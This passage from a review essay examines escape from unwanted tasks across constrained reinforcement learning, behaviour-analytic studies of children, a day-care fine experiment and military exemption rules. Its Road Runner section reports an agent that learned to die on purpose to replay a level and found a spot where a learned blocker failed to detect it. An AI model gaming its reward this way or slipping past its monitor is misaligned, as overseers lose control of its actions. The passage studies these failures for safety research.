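3. It multiplies the result by the maximum probability allowed for that limit. This is 1 for hard limits, such as a ban on hitting the ground with the body. For soft limits, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.
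4. It takes the largest of these numbers as d.
5. It multiplies the step's reward by 1 − d and tells the learning algorithm that the episode ended with probability d. All later rewards therefore also count for only 1 − d of their value.

For example, the soft limit on a joint's torque, or turning force, is 3 newton-metres. If a joint applies 4 newton-metres, it exceeds the limit by 1, and if the largest recent excess is about 2, the violation is half the maximum. With a maximum probability of 0.25, d is 0.125, so this step's reward and all later rewards count for 87.5% of their value. Three steps in a row at d = 0.25 reduce later rewards to 42% of their value.

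The simulated robot keeps moving after a violation, because termination happens only in the calculation of reward. The robot can therefore practise recovering, and it loses less reward for a smaller violation than for a larger one. On flat ground in simulation, a robot trained this way earned 683 points on average and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. An existing method for constrained problems earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time.

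The physical robot then had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79% of attempts overall but in only 42.5% of attempts to climb stairs sideways, which it often refused to do. By refusing, it lost the reward for following its speed command but broke no limit, so refusal was a permitted exit in the terms of the formal model.

Chane-Sane and colleagues also trained a version in which failing to follow the speed command counted as a violation. Success on the sideways stairs rose to 85%, but across all obstacles, the time spent above the torque limit rose from 0.5% to 1.7%. The researchers suggest that this version was more likely to explore unsafe movements to do the task. Removing a way to avoid the task would have that effect, but the two versions also differed in how the robot was rewarded, so this may not be the whole explanation.

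### When a violation discounts the penalties

CaT reduces all rewards by the same factor, so it has the same problem with negative rewards as the multiplying scheme that Alcaraz rejected. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues noticed the problem while training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work under lunar gravity (*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, 2026). Engineers usually discourage jerky or wasteful movement by subtracting a penalty from the task reward at each step. CaT multiplies this whole amount by 1 − d, which shrinks the penalty as well as the task reward.

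Suppose the task reward is 1 and the penalty for using too much power is 3, so the step is worth 1 − 3 = −2. If the robot also breaks a soft limit and d is 0.25, the task reward falls to 0.75 and the penalty to 2.25. The step is then worth −1.5, which is half a point better than without the violation. If the robot breaks a hard limit, d is 1 and the step is worth 0, which is better still.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that the penalties and the limits often apply to the same movements. Power rises with a joint's torque and speed, which both have limits. A movement that wastes power is therefore likely to break a limit too, which shrinks the penalty just when the engineer needs it. After a hard violation, the penalty vanishes, so using less power no longer improves the robot's reward.

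They overstate the problem when they describe the violating robot as "rewarded twice over", with the benefit of the violation and a smaller penalty. The violation also shrinks the task reward and everything the robot would earn later. If the step is worth −2 and later rewards are worth 20, the total without a violation is 18. A violation with d = 0.25 multiplies this by 0.75, which gives 13.5, a loss of 4.5 points. The multiplication alone favors a violation only when the step and everything after it add up to less than zero.

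| Total reward from this step on | No violation | Soft violation, d = 0.25 | Hard violation, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1, penalty 3, nothing afterwards | −2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Reward 1, penalty 3, later rewards worth 20 | 18 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Reward 1, bonus 0.2 instead of a penalty, nothing afterwards | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

An untrained robot is the most likely to match the first row. It earns little for the task and incurs large penalties for clumsy movement, so its expected total may well be negative. It could then learn to break limits before it learns the task.

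Chane-Sane and colleagues, who introduced CaT, rule this problem out by assuming that rewards are never negative, although Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues say the original work does not address it. Chane-Sane and colleagues make the assumption "for simplicity" and do not warn what happens without it. They add that it loses no generality as long as rewards have a lower bound, presumably because an engineer can add a constant to make them all positive. But the size of that constant matters when episodes can end early. A larger constant gives the robot more to lose from a violation, which may make it too cautious to do the task well.

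### Replacing penalties with bonuses

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues recommend making every reward zero or more. They give a bonus for low power that shrinks as power rises, instead of subtracting points for high power. For the legs, the bonus is 0.5 at zero power, about 0.18 at 450 watts and about 0.07 at 900 watts. They treat jerky movements in the same way, and they rescale a measure of balance to run from 0 to 1.

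With no negative rewards, multiplying by 1 − d can only reduce the robot's total, as in the example in the last row of the table. A hard violation still reduces every bonus to zero, so power use has no effect on the total, but zero is now the worst possible total rather than an improvement on a negative one.

A robot may still break a limit if doing so helps enough with the task. At d = 0.25, a violation increases the final total if it raises the total before the reduction by more than a third. The lunar robot had a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second and ten seconds to reach targets up to 2.5 metres away, so to reach the farthest ones without breaking the limit, it had to move at that speed all the way. It exceeded the limit 11.6% of the time, which Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues regard as a reasonable compromise between the task and the limit.

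Positive rewards can also encourage an agent to delay finishing. This robot could not gain by delaying, because every episode lasted ten seconds. An engineer who followed the same advice in a task that ends on completion would have to check for stalling.

The experiments do not test whether the flaw affects real training. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained one policy with all the limits, one without soft limits, and two that each lacked one limit. Without soft limits, the robot exceeded the knee-torque limit 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.006% with all the limits. When they removed only the limit on how far the leg joints could move from their normal position, the robot broke that limit 52.9% of the time instead of 6.5%.

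These results are good evidence that the limits change the robot's behaviour. But the paper includes no policy trained with ordinary penalties, so its results don't show how often the flaw causes violations or how much the bonuses help. Testing this would require training the same robot under the same limits, once with penalties and once with bonuses. If the derivation holds in practice, the robot trained with penalties should break more limits, especially early in training when its totals are negative.

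A second paper from the same group, *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026), describes another way CaT can weaken its own sanction. The group trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a piece of tumbling debris and hold it still. A speed limit of 0.01 metres per second protects the grip, but the spacecraft has to approach at about 0.1, which exceeds the limit by 0.09. CaT scales later violations by that excess, so drifting 0.01 over the limit while holding the debris counts as only a ninth of the maximum, and d is about 0.03.

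This problem arises even if every reward is positive, because the spacecraft loses almost nothing by drifting. The remedy was a loose speed limit throughout and a strict one only during contact. The strict limit has its own scale and a higher maximum probability, which raise d for the same drift to about 0.5. The paper reports that training with a single limit failed as predicted.

### Imitation learning

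In the examples so far, an engineer chose whether rewards would be positive or negative. In imitation learning, the formula that turns a judgement into a reward can determine the sign. In one common arrangement, a second program estimates the probability, D, that a step came from the human demonstrator rather than the agent. The agent receives a higher reward for steps with a higher D.

If the reward is the natural logarithm of D, it is never positive. An agent that imitates well for ten steps, with D at 0.9 each time, gets a total of about −1.05, while one that ends the episode at once with a clumsy step, with D at 0.5, gets about −0.69. Training favours the clumsy ending even though every step of the longer run was a better imitation. This explains how the agents in the 2020 study of neutral reward functions could finish sooner and succeed less often when their rewards were negative.

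Another formula, −log(1 − D), has the opposite bias. It is never negative, so an agent can raise its total by staying in the episode, even with mediocre imitation. The reward log D − log(1 − D) is zero when D is 0.5, positive for steps that look more human and negative for steps that look less human. This removes the built-in preference for short or long episodes, although an agent that imitates badly still loses points at every step and may gain by stopping. Another remedy, which Martin and colleagues suggested for AIXI, is to give the final state its own reward.

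### An agent that died to replay a level

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that collects seed and runs from a coyote. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe and tried to train an agent that never died there. Left to itself, the agent learned to die on purpose at a precise moment, which returned it to an earlier part of the first level. It could score more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

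Dying let the agent avoid the harder second level, but did not end a run of negative rewards. The second level was a burden only compared with replaying the first. Dying was also a way to earn more points, so avoiding the harder level and earning points were the same thing, and the example fits the idea of escape only loosely.

Saunders and colleagues first tried to prevent catastrophes by blocking them. A person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and stopped it whenever it was about to die on the first level. They then trained a program, the blocker, to imitate the person. The agent received a penalty for every blocked attempt. At first, deaths were rare. After 16 million frames of play, the agent found a new way to die, by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The blocker apparently did not detect the danger in that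 unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no supervision.

The agent could carry out this plan, and get the replay without a penalty, only when the blocker failed to detect the attempt. If the blocker detected it, the agent got a penalty and no replay. Better detection therefore deterred the act, whereas it would not deter the worker who wants to be dismissed. When Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's training examples and retrained it, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision.

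The agent's scores help show which deaths were deliberate. The death rate jumped a few times before the agent found the corner, but its score fell during those jumps. Saunders and colleagues concluded that those deaths were failures of the blocker, not a way to score. After the agent learned to use the corner, it died often and scored well.

### Why a sufficient penalty did not stop the deaths

Saunders and colleagues also tried a penalty without blocking. In Road Runner, they set the penalty for dying 15,000 points above the best score unsupervised agents had reached. No replay could earn that many points, so dying could not be a rational way to gain points. The agent died much less often than an unsupervised one, but its death rate did not appear to be falling to zero.

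Researchers investigated the cause in Pong, a simple table-tennis game, where they had forbidden the agent to move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. The ordinary game neither rewards nor punishes that movement, but an agent that had mastered the game kept attempting it about once in a hundred episodes.

One possible cause was that the agent chose its actions partly at random. Another was that, as it went on learning, it could forget what it had learned about the forbidden zone and have to try it again. Saunders and colleagues tested both by removing the randomness and stopping further learning. When they removed only the randomness, the rate rose from 0.012 to 0.079 attempts per episode. When they stopped only the learning, it fell to 0.003, and when they did both, it fell to zero. They concluded that forgetting was the main problem.

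Repeated violations are weak evidence that an agent is breaking a rule to escape an unwanted task. The Pong agent had no burden to escape and nothing to gain in the forbidden zone, yet it kept returning there despite a very large penalty. The Road Runner case is stronger evidence because the agent's score rose with its deaths, and it found a new way to die after the blocker prevented the old one.

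### What simulation can isolate

A simulation allows a cleaner test than either game because the designer sets both the burden and the penalty. An experimenter could keep the penalty for a violation fixed and increase only the negative reward for each step of work. If agents commit violations to escape the work, violations should become common once agents lose more reward by finishing the task than by taking the penalty. Sun and colleagues varied the final reward, and Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues varied the limits, but neither group varied the burden alone.

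The burden in such a test would still be only a number that someone had chosen. Doubling every reward and penalty in the maze leaves the best route unchanged, so a loss of 0.1 per step is meaningful only relative to the other numbers. An experimenter cannot set a pupil's dislike of school in the same way, and has to infer it from what the pupil does to avoid going.

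## Experiments on punishment and escape in people

Psychologists have studied escape from unwanted tasks mostly in children with developmental disabilities who hit, scream or injure themselves when an adult gives them work. Some of this behaviour is *escape-maintained*, meaning it persists because it has led to the removal of something unpleasant. For example, if a child hits the teacher and the teacher takes the worksheet away, the child becomes more likely to hit when the next worksheet appears. Behaviour analysts call this negative reinforcement. It differs from punishment because it makes the behaviour more common.

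The child can behave this way without planning to, as the simulated robot did. Such experiments can therefore show that relief keeps a behaviour going, but not that anyone weighed the relief against a penalty and chose to break a rule.

### Functional analysis

A functional analysis is an experiment on one person that changes what a behaviour brings and counts how often the behaviour occurs. Slocum, Gottlieb and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment and Treatment of Target Behavior Maintained by Social Avoidance*, describe the usual procedure. A therapist runs repeated sessions of 5 or 10 minutes under different conditions:

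- In the attention condition, the therapist withholds attention and gives it briefly after each instance of the behaviour.
- In the tangible condition, the therapist takes away a favourite object and returns it for about 30 seconds after each instance.
- In the escape condition, the therapist sets tasks, such as homework, and allows a break of about 30 seconds after each instance.
- In the control condition, the child has toys and attention and receives no instructions.

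If the behaviour is much more common in the escape condition than in the control condition, breaks from work probably help maintain it.

*Effectiveness of a Brief Functional Analysis and Functional Communication Training* describes a study of three children conducted by video link. One child, Sasmita, averaged six instances of challenging behaviour per session with demands and none in the attention and play sessions, which suggests that the behaviour served to escape demands. Another, Daniel, averaged ten instances with demands and five in the attention sessions, so his behaviour seemed to bring him both breaks and attention. Sending Daniel out of the room would end both the demands and the attention, so his response would be hard to predict.

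A functional analysis could itself teach a child that the behaviour brings a break, because the therapist gives one after every instance, which a parent or teacher may never do. Sasmita's and Daniel's behaviour increased from one demand session to the next, as we would expect if they were learning this. The analysis is therefore better evidence that breaks can maintain a behaviour than that they originally caused it.

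Thomas, Ludwig and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Vision Impairment (CVI)-informed assessment and treatment of challenging behavior*, describe Adam, a six-year-old with autism and an intellectual disability who could not speak and had no accepted way to refuse a task. His parents asked him to do very little, to keep him from injuring himself. In a functional analysis that his mother carried out at home, he hit, bit or threw things about 3.3 times a minute when she gave him tasks, and he cooperated with only 18% of them.

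To separate demands from other causes of aggression, Carr, Newsom and Binkoff (1980), in *Escape as a factor in the aggressive behavior of two retarded children*, put each child in several situations with demands and several without. Both were often aggressive when they faced demands and rarely otherwise. When the researchers introduced a signal associated with the end of demands, aggression fell almost to zero.

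If a child stops hitting after a signal that a task is about to end, this doesn't show whether he was hitting to end the task or because demands upset him. A child hitting to end the task would no longer have a reason to, and a child upset by demands would also calm down at that point.

It can also be unclear which part of the situation the child wants to escape. An adult who sets a task usually talks to the child, sits close by and may guide the child's hands. Slocum and colleagues studied five autistic people aged 13 to 19, all with intellectual disabilities, who seemed to want to escape this contact rather than the work. The therapist talked to them continuously and also touched three of them. Whenever the behaviour occurred, the therapist stopped this contact for 30 seconds.

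The researchers then tried different kinds of contact and timed how long each took to set off the behaviour. A shorter time suggested more unpleasant contact. These times rank burdens for a particular person, which is useful in practice because easier work would do little for someone who wants the adult to go away. However, the formal model requires the burden and a penalty to be on the same scale, and this method does not provide one.

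### How often escape maintains the behaviour

*Chaining Differential Reinforcement of Compliance and Functional Communication Training* (Ferris, Howard and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that escape maintained the behaviour in 25.9% of published cases. Slocum and colleagues cite a different review, in which 32% of functional analyses found negative reinforcement. Negative reinforcement is broader than escape from tasks because it includes escape from people, noise or anything else unpleasant.

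The share also depends on who the researchers studied. In *Preliminary Data on Behavioral Profiles of Youth with Neurodevelopmental Disorders and Trauma*, functional analyses identified escape in nine of 21 young people, or 43%. Another six analyses gave no clear result, often because the behaviour hardly occurred during the tests. Without those six, the share is 60%.

How often escape is the reason for a behaviour also depends on the behaviour. *A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment* examined 14 autistic children in hospital who ran away from the adults looking after them. The functional analyses did not identify escape from demands as the reason for any of them, even though running away seems like the most literal form of escape. Ten ran at least partly to get to an object or activity they wanted. The other four ran without any reward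 that other people controlled, perhaps because they enjoyed running.

Many children have more than one reason for their problem behaviour, and reviewers can count these reasons differently. *Telehealth-enabled behavioral treatment for problem behaviors in boys with fragile X syndrome*, a randomised trial, studied boys with an inherited condition that often causes intellectual disability. Of the 30 boys in the treatment group, 20 had several social reasons for their behaviour, most commonly both getting objects and escaping demands or changes of activity. A review that puts such boys in a "multiple" category will report a lower share for escape than one that counts each reason separately.

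All these figures come from people whose behaviour was serious enough to study or treat. They show that escape is a common explanation for such behaviour in clinics, but not how often an ordinary pupil misbehaves to get out of work.

### Time-out that makes behaviour worse

In a time-out, short for "time-out from positive reinforcement", an adult briefly withdraws attention and access to toys after a child misbehaves, sometimes by moving the child to a chair or another room. It works as a punishment only if the child would rather have stayed where he was. A time-out during an unwanted lesson also gives the child a break from the lesson.

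Plummer, Baer and LeBlanc (1977), in *Functional considerations in the use of procedural timeout and in effective alternative*, reported two experiments, each with a single child, in special preschool classes. In the first, they combined a typical time-out with rewards and regularly paced instructions from the teacher. They then changed the combination and later restored it, at different times for each of two teachers. Time-out was followed by more of the disruption it was supposed to reduce. Because the changes were staggered, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. A plausible one is that time-out gave the child a rest from the teacher's instructions. But we cannot judge from one child how often this happens.

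Time-out can also backfire when there is no task to escape, if it gives the person a chance to do something rewarding. In *Some Determinants of the Reinforcing and Punishing Effects of Timeout*, Solnick, Rincover and Peterson (1977) used time-out to try to reduce a six-year-old autistic girl's tantrums, but they increased substantially. By repeatedly changing and restoring the conditions, the researchers traced most of the increase to the opportunity for self-stimulation during time-out, meaning repetitive behaviour, such as rocking or hand-flapping, that a person seems to find rewarding in itself.

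The second experiment by Solnick and colleagues involved a 16-year-old boy who spat and injured himself. Time-out had failed with him as well, but it began to work as a punishment when they made his ordinary surroundings more interesting, because he then had more to lose by leaving them.

*When Timeout Works Some of the Time* (Taylor and Miller, 1997) reported that time-out worked for pupils whose behaviour, according to functional assessment, brought them attention from the teacher, but not for those whose behaviour got them out of work. Time-out takes attention away from the first group but gives the second group the break they wanted. A school that averaged the two groups could conclude that time-out has little effect, even though it was improving some pupils' behaviour and making others' worse.

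Most parents who use time-out probably don't have this problem. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, a meta-analysis of experiments that changed one parenting behaviour at a time, found that children complied more when parents used time-out after a refusal. Briefly ignoring the child also increased compliance, but praise did not. The cases from the 1970s show that time-out can fail badly for a particular child, not that it usually fails. A functional analysis gives some warning of when it will fail.

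### Continuing the task

If a child hits to end a task, the most direct remedy is to continue the task after he hits. Behaviour analysts call this escape extinction. It applies the formal model's result that returning the actor to the task removes the gain from the act. It also tests whether the break was keeping the behaviour going, because it removes only the break and leaves the demands in place.

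In a common version, the therapist tells the child what to do, then shows him, and then physically guides him through it. Hitting no longer gets him a break at any stage.

Some of the evidence that extinction matters comes from treatments that left it out. *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction* (MacNaul, Cividini-Motta and Randall, 2024) describes earlier work by Hagopian and colleagues on 21 cases. In 11 of them, therapists taught the person to ask for what they had been getting through the problem behaviour, but the behaviour still produced it too. None of the 11 reached the target of a 90% reduction, and problem behaviour rose by 17.4% on average. The therapists then added extinction, punishment or both.

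This result makes sense because the child already knows that hitting works, and he gains nothing by switching to asking if both bring the same break.

Extinction can be very unpleasant, however. The behaviour often becomes more frequent or intense before it declines, and some people become aggressive. MacNaul and colleagues report that autistic people who have been through extinction have raised concerns about it. They also point out that withholding the break is sometimes impossible or unethical. A therapist cannot safely continue a reading lesson while a strong teenager is punching her, and cannot ignore a child who is banging his head on the floor.

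### Asking for a break

Carr and Durand (1985) introduced functional communication training, which teaches a child an acceptable way to get what he had been getting through problem behaviour. A child who screams to end a task might learn to use a permitted exit instead, such as saying "break" or touching a card.

Ferris and colleagues compared this method with rewarding cooperation in three children at an outpatient clinic: Allan, aged 10, Emily, aged 13, and Liam, aged 9. Before treatment, problem behaviour brought a 20-second break with toys. During both treatments, problem behaviour no longer brought the break. The child could instead get it by touching a "break/toys" card in one treatment, or by completing one instruction, such as answering a multiplication question or tidying up a toy, in the other.

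The researchers alternated the two treatments in five-minute sessions, using a coloured card to tell the children which rule applied. Later they combined the treatments, so a child had to follow an instruction before the break card became available.

| Problem behaviours per minute | Before treatment | Asking for a break | Completing an instruction | Instruction first, then asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
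| Allan | 2.59 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Emily | 2.59 | 0.24 | 2.62 | 0.50 |
| Liam | 2.79 | 0.43 | 1.09 | 0.77 |

Asking for a break reduced problem behaviour the most in all three children, but it left the work undone. Allan followed fewer than 1% of instructions when he could ask for a break instead. He got a break immediately every time he asked and could ask again 20 seconds later, so he had no reason to work.

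Functional analyses had found that all three children behaved this way both to escape demands and to get toys. Each break provided both, so the results do not separate the effect of escaping work from that of getting toys. Liam, for example, may have touched the card mainly for the iPad.

MacNaul and colleagues tested whether children would replace problem behaviour with requests if requests brought a better reward, even without extinction, so that problem behaviour was still rewarded. They worked with four autistic children at home and varied how soon the reward came, how long it lasted and how good it was. For a child who cared most about speed, for example, a request might bring the reward at once while problem behaviour brought it after a delay. Both versions of the treatment reduced problem behaviour and increased communication in all four children.

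Only one of the four, ten-year-old Leo, was trying to escape work. The researchers asked him to read from a book, and could offer him a longer break or one that included his favourite items. The comparison also makes the treatment look stronger than it might be in ordinary life, because the researchers gave problem behaviour the better reward before treatment. Still, the result fits the formal model, in which a permitted exit works if it is better than the prohibited act.

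Families have to keep up communication training every day. In the fragile X trial, 24 of the 30 families assigned to it completed it. Most of those who withdrew cited illness, work or scheduling, but one caregiver left because the treatment was hard to carry out while the problem behaviour was happening.

### Rewarding cooperation

When Ferris and colleagues required the children to complete an instruction before each break, Allan followed 98% of instructions and Liam 90%. Emily followed all of them in every session except one, when she followed none. But her problem behaviour was as frequent as before treatment, at about 2.6 instances a minute.

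For Emily, the researchers counted only "oppositional statements" as problem behaviour, which helps explain this result. These included refusing, arguing, swearing and complaining about the work, but not aggression. She did her multiplication and kept objecting to it. Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the treatment. A complaint does little harm compared with a punch, and a child who stops complaining has lost one way of telling adults that something is wrong.

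Given a choice, all three children picked the treatment in which they could ask for a break, ten times out of ten. That treatment gave them the same break for less work, so their choice isn't surprising. Emily and Liam had also used communication training before, which may have made it more attractive to them.

The combined treatment was meant to get the children to do the work while still letting them ask for a break. The researchers gradually raised the number of instructions that came before the break card from one to five. In their final two sessions at five instructions, Allan and Emily showed no problem behaviour and Liam showed 0.1 instances a minute. The children followed between 88% and 100% of instructions.

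As the number of instructions rose, problem behaviour returned in some sessions. In Liam's worst session it reached 8.1 instances a minute, almost three times his average before treatment. Allan's behaviour was also worse at the start of the combined treatment than under either treatment alone. Five short instructions are far fewer than a student must follow in a school day. Treatment continued beyond that level after the study ended, but the paper does not report those results.

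CEUey's *Resource Packet* (2018), a training course for behaviour analysts, includes a journal article describing a boy with developmental delays whose treatment worked best when cooperation brought praise, toys and social contact as well as a break. The article suggests that good enough rewards for cooperation might draw a person away from problem behaviour even if that behaviour still brings a break. This remedy lowers b by rewarding the task, and it avoids a struggle over whether the child may stop.

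Rewarding obedience can put too much emphasis on compliance, and Ferris and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that this can teach people with disabilities to follow any instruction, including an unsafe one. Even their combined treatment made a child work before he could leave, so he could not refuse immediately. They suggest offering work and escape at the same time, and making the task rewarding enough that the child chooses it.

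### Making the task less unpleasant

Adam's treatment shows how an apparent refusal can come from a task the child finds too hard. He had a visual impairment caused by his brain rather than his eyes, so he was slow to make sense of what he saw. After a specialist assessed his vision, his mother began holding objects at or above his eye level, showing them one at a time and moving them slightly to attract his attention. She also waited 20 seconds instead of five before prompting him again.

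Thomas, Ludwig and colleagues concluded that these changes to the task were essential to treating his behaviour effectively. His mother also rewarded cooperation and stopped giving breaks after problem behaviour (extinction). But if a child cannot see what he is being asked to match, extinction alone would keep him in a task he cannot do.

Other burdens are harder to reduce. Slocum and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Harper and colleagues of four people who wanted to escape social contact. The researchers paired contact with food and favourite objects, then introduced it gradually, but still gave a break after problem behaviour. This did not reduce the behaviour enough, so they also had to reward appropriate contact and stop giving those breaks.

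One possible reason is that Harper and colleagues guessed which kinds of contact would be most unpleasant. Slocum and colleagues used each person's timed results to introduce the least unpleasant kinds first, while also providing favourite items and rewarding an acceptable request. Problem behaviour fell in four of the five participants. Because the treatment had several parts, the study does not show how much of the improvement came from making contact less unpleasant.

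Changing a task to make it less unpleasant takes more work from the therapist, who needs time to find out what makes it unpleasant, and some tasks cannot be changed much. But the person being treated does not have to do the task in its original form, and the approach remains useful when an adult cannot prevent a dangerous act from ending the task.

### Time-out in parent training

Parents often use time-out after a child refuses an instruction, which gives the child a way to escape the task. For example, if a boy refuses to put away his toys and his father has him sit on a chair for three minutes, then tidies up himself, the boy gets a short rest instead of a chore.

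Current guidance is meant to prevent this. EBSCO's *Time-out and Disruptive Behaviors in Children* advises that time-out should not provide an escape from undesirable tasks. In Parent-Child Interaction Therapy, a programme where a therapist coaches parents while they play with their child, the parent repeats the original instruction after time-out. If the child refuses again, he goes back to the time-out chair. He still has to do the task afterwards, so refusing only delays it.

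Woodfield, Brodd and Hetrick (2021), in *Time-Out with Young Children*, stress that time-out is a series of steps, and that omitting one or using them inconsistently can make disruptive behaviour worse. In three surveys they describe, most parents thought the purpose of time-out was for the child to think about what he had done. A parent who believes this might reasonably consider the matter finished once the child has had time to think, and so forget the toys.

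Ending time-out early can cause the same problem. A child may cry and scream more when parents first use time-out, and *Clinician Maladaptive Anxious Avoidance in the Context of Implementation of Evidence-Based Interventions* warns that a therapist who abandons the procedure midway can reinforce the crying and screaming. The child then learns to escape the time-out as well as the chore.

The distress is a real drawback, and many parents worry that time-out harms children. Woodfield and colleagues cite reviews that found no evidence of harm when parents use it calmly, predictably and infrequently, though their article is a guide for therapists rather than a systematic review. The programme first uses child-led play to improve the relationship between parent and child, which should give the child more to lose during time-out. Solnick and colleagues did something similar by enriching the boy's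 surroundings.

### A fine that parents treated as a price

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known experiment on a penalty that backfired. The experiment followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Some parents collected their children late, so a member of staff had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine throughout the study.

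Late collection at the six centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks. It stayed high after the centres abolished the fine near the end of the study. There was no similar rise at the centres without a fine, so a general change in traffic or working hours is unlikely to explain the result.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that the fine changed how parents thought about being late. A late parent had been imposing on the staff and might feel guilty, but once there was a fine, the parent was paying for extra care. Suppose half an hour more at work is worth 12 to a mother, and the embarrassment of arriving late feels like a loss of 15, so she comes on time. If a fine of 10 replaces the embarrassment, she gains 2 by being late. When the centre abolishes the fine, she gains 12 by being late unless the embarrassment returns.

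They also considered a simpler explanation. Parents may not have known how the centres would respond to repeated lateness, and some may have feared that their child would be excluded. From the small fine, parents would have learned that nothing worse was likely to happen, and they would still have known this after it was abolished. The experiment measured lateness rather than parents' reasons, so its results cannot distinguish this explanation from the one about guilt.

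In both explanations, the fine fails because it makes the total sanction smaller than the one parents had previously felt or feared. Parents gain extra time by arriving late, whether or not the centre charges them, so a large enough fine should restore punctuality. In the example, any fine above 12 would do so. The suspended truant is different because the sanction itself gives him time at home. The Haifa centres tried only one size of fine, so the experiment did not test whether a larger one would restore punctuality, which is the prediction that would best distinguish a penalty that is too small from one that people want to receive.

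## Conscription, discharge, suspension and other rules in practice

Armies, schools and courts have rules that remove people from a duty, and some people have broken a rule or disqualified themselves to get out of it. These cases involve heavier burdens and graver acts than researchers could create in an experiment. However, official records usually show what someone did and what followed, not why they did it. The most useful records come from places where an authority changed the rule and people then changed their behaviour.

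### Exemptions from military service

An army has to excuse recruits who are too ill to serve, which gives a healthy recruit who dreads service a reason to appear ill. In the United States, Article 83 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice prohibits malingering, which it defines as faking an illness or injuring oneself "with the intent to avoid work, duty, or service". The prosecutor has to prove that intent, because a soldier who hurts himself through carelessness is not guilty. The army can punish a soldier who faked an illness and send him back to duty, but a soldier who has really disabled himself stays out of service whatever his sentence.

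South Korea used to excuse some heavily tattooed men from active duty. Its medical examiners give each man a grade, with grades 1 to 3 meaning active duty and grade 4 meaning supplementary service, such as social service work. According to Yang's *'Even with Tattoos' or 'Gaining Weight', You Still Go to the Military*, men could get grade 4 if they had many tattoos, or tattoos in exposed places that made other people uncomfortable. The lower grade was not a punishment, but getting tattooed to avoid active duty was a crime.

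Asia Economy's *Daegu District Court Sentences 20s with Full-Body Tattoos to 2 Years Probation* describes a 26-year-old who began having a tiger and a goblin tattooed on his back in 2013. He still received grade 3, and then had his arms, legs and the rest of his body tattooed. When he enlisted in 2020, the army sent him home, and examiners lowered him to grade 4. The court gave him a suspended one-year prison sentence and 120 hours of community service. Asia Economy's *20s Man Covered in Tattoos, Tried to Evade Military Service with Tricks* describes another man, who had his arms, back, legs and abdomen tattooed between June and September 2018 and enlisted that December. He was also sent home with grade 4 and later received a suspended prison sentence.

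In both cases, the order of events suggests a motive. The Daegu man added tattoos after learning that the ones he had did not excuse him, and the other man finished his about three months before enlisting. But someone who simply likes tattoos could have the same history, so the courts had to distinguish between the two explanations.

The government later removed the incentive by abolishing the tattoo rule, so heavily tattooed men now go into active service regardless of why they got their tattoos. Yang links the change to men who had used tattoos to avoid service, while Asia Economy's *Even with a dragon tattoo on the body* says it reflected more tolerant attitudes.

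The army lost little by ignoring tattoos, because they do not stop a man from being a soldier. It cannot ignore illness, so the same revision adjusted the medical exemptions instead of abolishing them. The revision widened the exemption for mental illness, so active duty is now open only to men with no current symptoms or mild ones. It narrowed the exemption for poor eyesight, so short-sightedness must now reach −13 dioptres instead of −11 to qualify for grade 4. Asia Economy's *Even Severely Obese Young Adults Enlist as Active Duty Soldiers* reports a similar plan for very high or low body weight. Narrower exemptions are harder to reach on purpose, but they also send some men into active service whom the old rules would have excused for good reason.

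Some countries, including Croatia and Latvia, exempt men with serious criminal convictions from conscription. It is hard to tell whether anyone commits crimes to avoid service, because court records don't show whether a thief wanted money or an exemption.

In South Korea, a prison sentence of eighteen months or more ended a man's duty to do military service. For years, judges commonly gave conscientious objectors exactly eighteen months to release them from that duty, because a shorter sentence would have exposed them to another call-up and conviction. Most of these men were Jehovah's Witnesses who refused to serve because of their faith and accepted prison as a consequence.

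The country's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that objectors must have a civilian alternative. That alternative now lasts 36 months, twice as long as the old prison sentence, but carries no criminal record.

A dispute in April 2026 was about proof rather than evasion. Asia News Network's *What defines 'gender transition'?* (2026) reports that a Seoul court refused to overturn a transgender woman's classification as eligible for alternative service. Military guidelines on transition refer to at least six months of hormone therapy. A fixed requirement like this saves officials from judging applicants' sincerity, but sincere applicants who do not meet it still have to serve.

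### Discharge for a statement

From 1994 to 2011, under the "don't ask, don't tell" policy, the United States armed forces discharged members who said they were gay. Recruiters could not ask about sexual orientation, but commanders could act on a member's own statement. Members who wanted to escape the rest of an enlistment, or the years of service owed for a paid education, could therefore do so by saying they were gay. The penalty itself released them from service, and detection was certain because they supplied the evidence.

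The Department of Defense's *Report to the Secretary of Defense* (1998) counted 597 discharges for homosexual conduct in 1994 and 997 in 1997. More than 80% of the 1997 cases were based on service members' statements, most of which the services believed were voluntary. These statements accounted for the increase, because discharges for homosexual acts and marriages had fallen by 20% over three years.

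Some figures are what we would expect if recruits were using the rule to leave. In 1997, 58% of those discharged had served for less than a year, and 212 of the Air Force's 309 cases occurred in basic training. Leaving this way also carried little official penalty. More than 98% of those discharged under the policy received an honourable, general or "uncharacterized" discharge, the last of which is the usual label for enlisted people who leave within 180 days.

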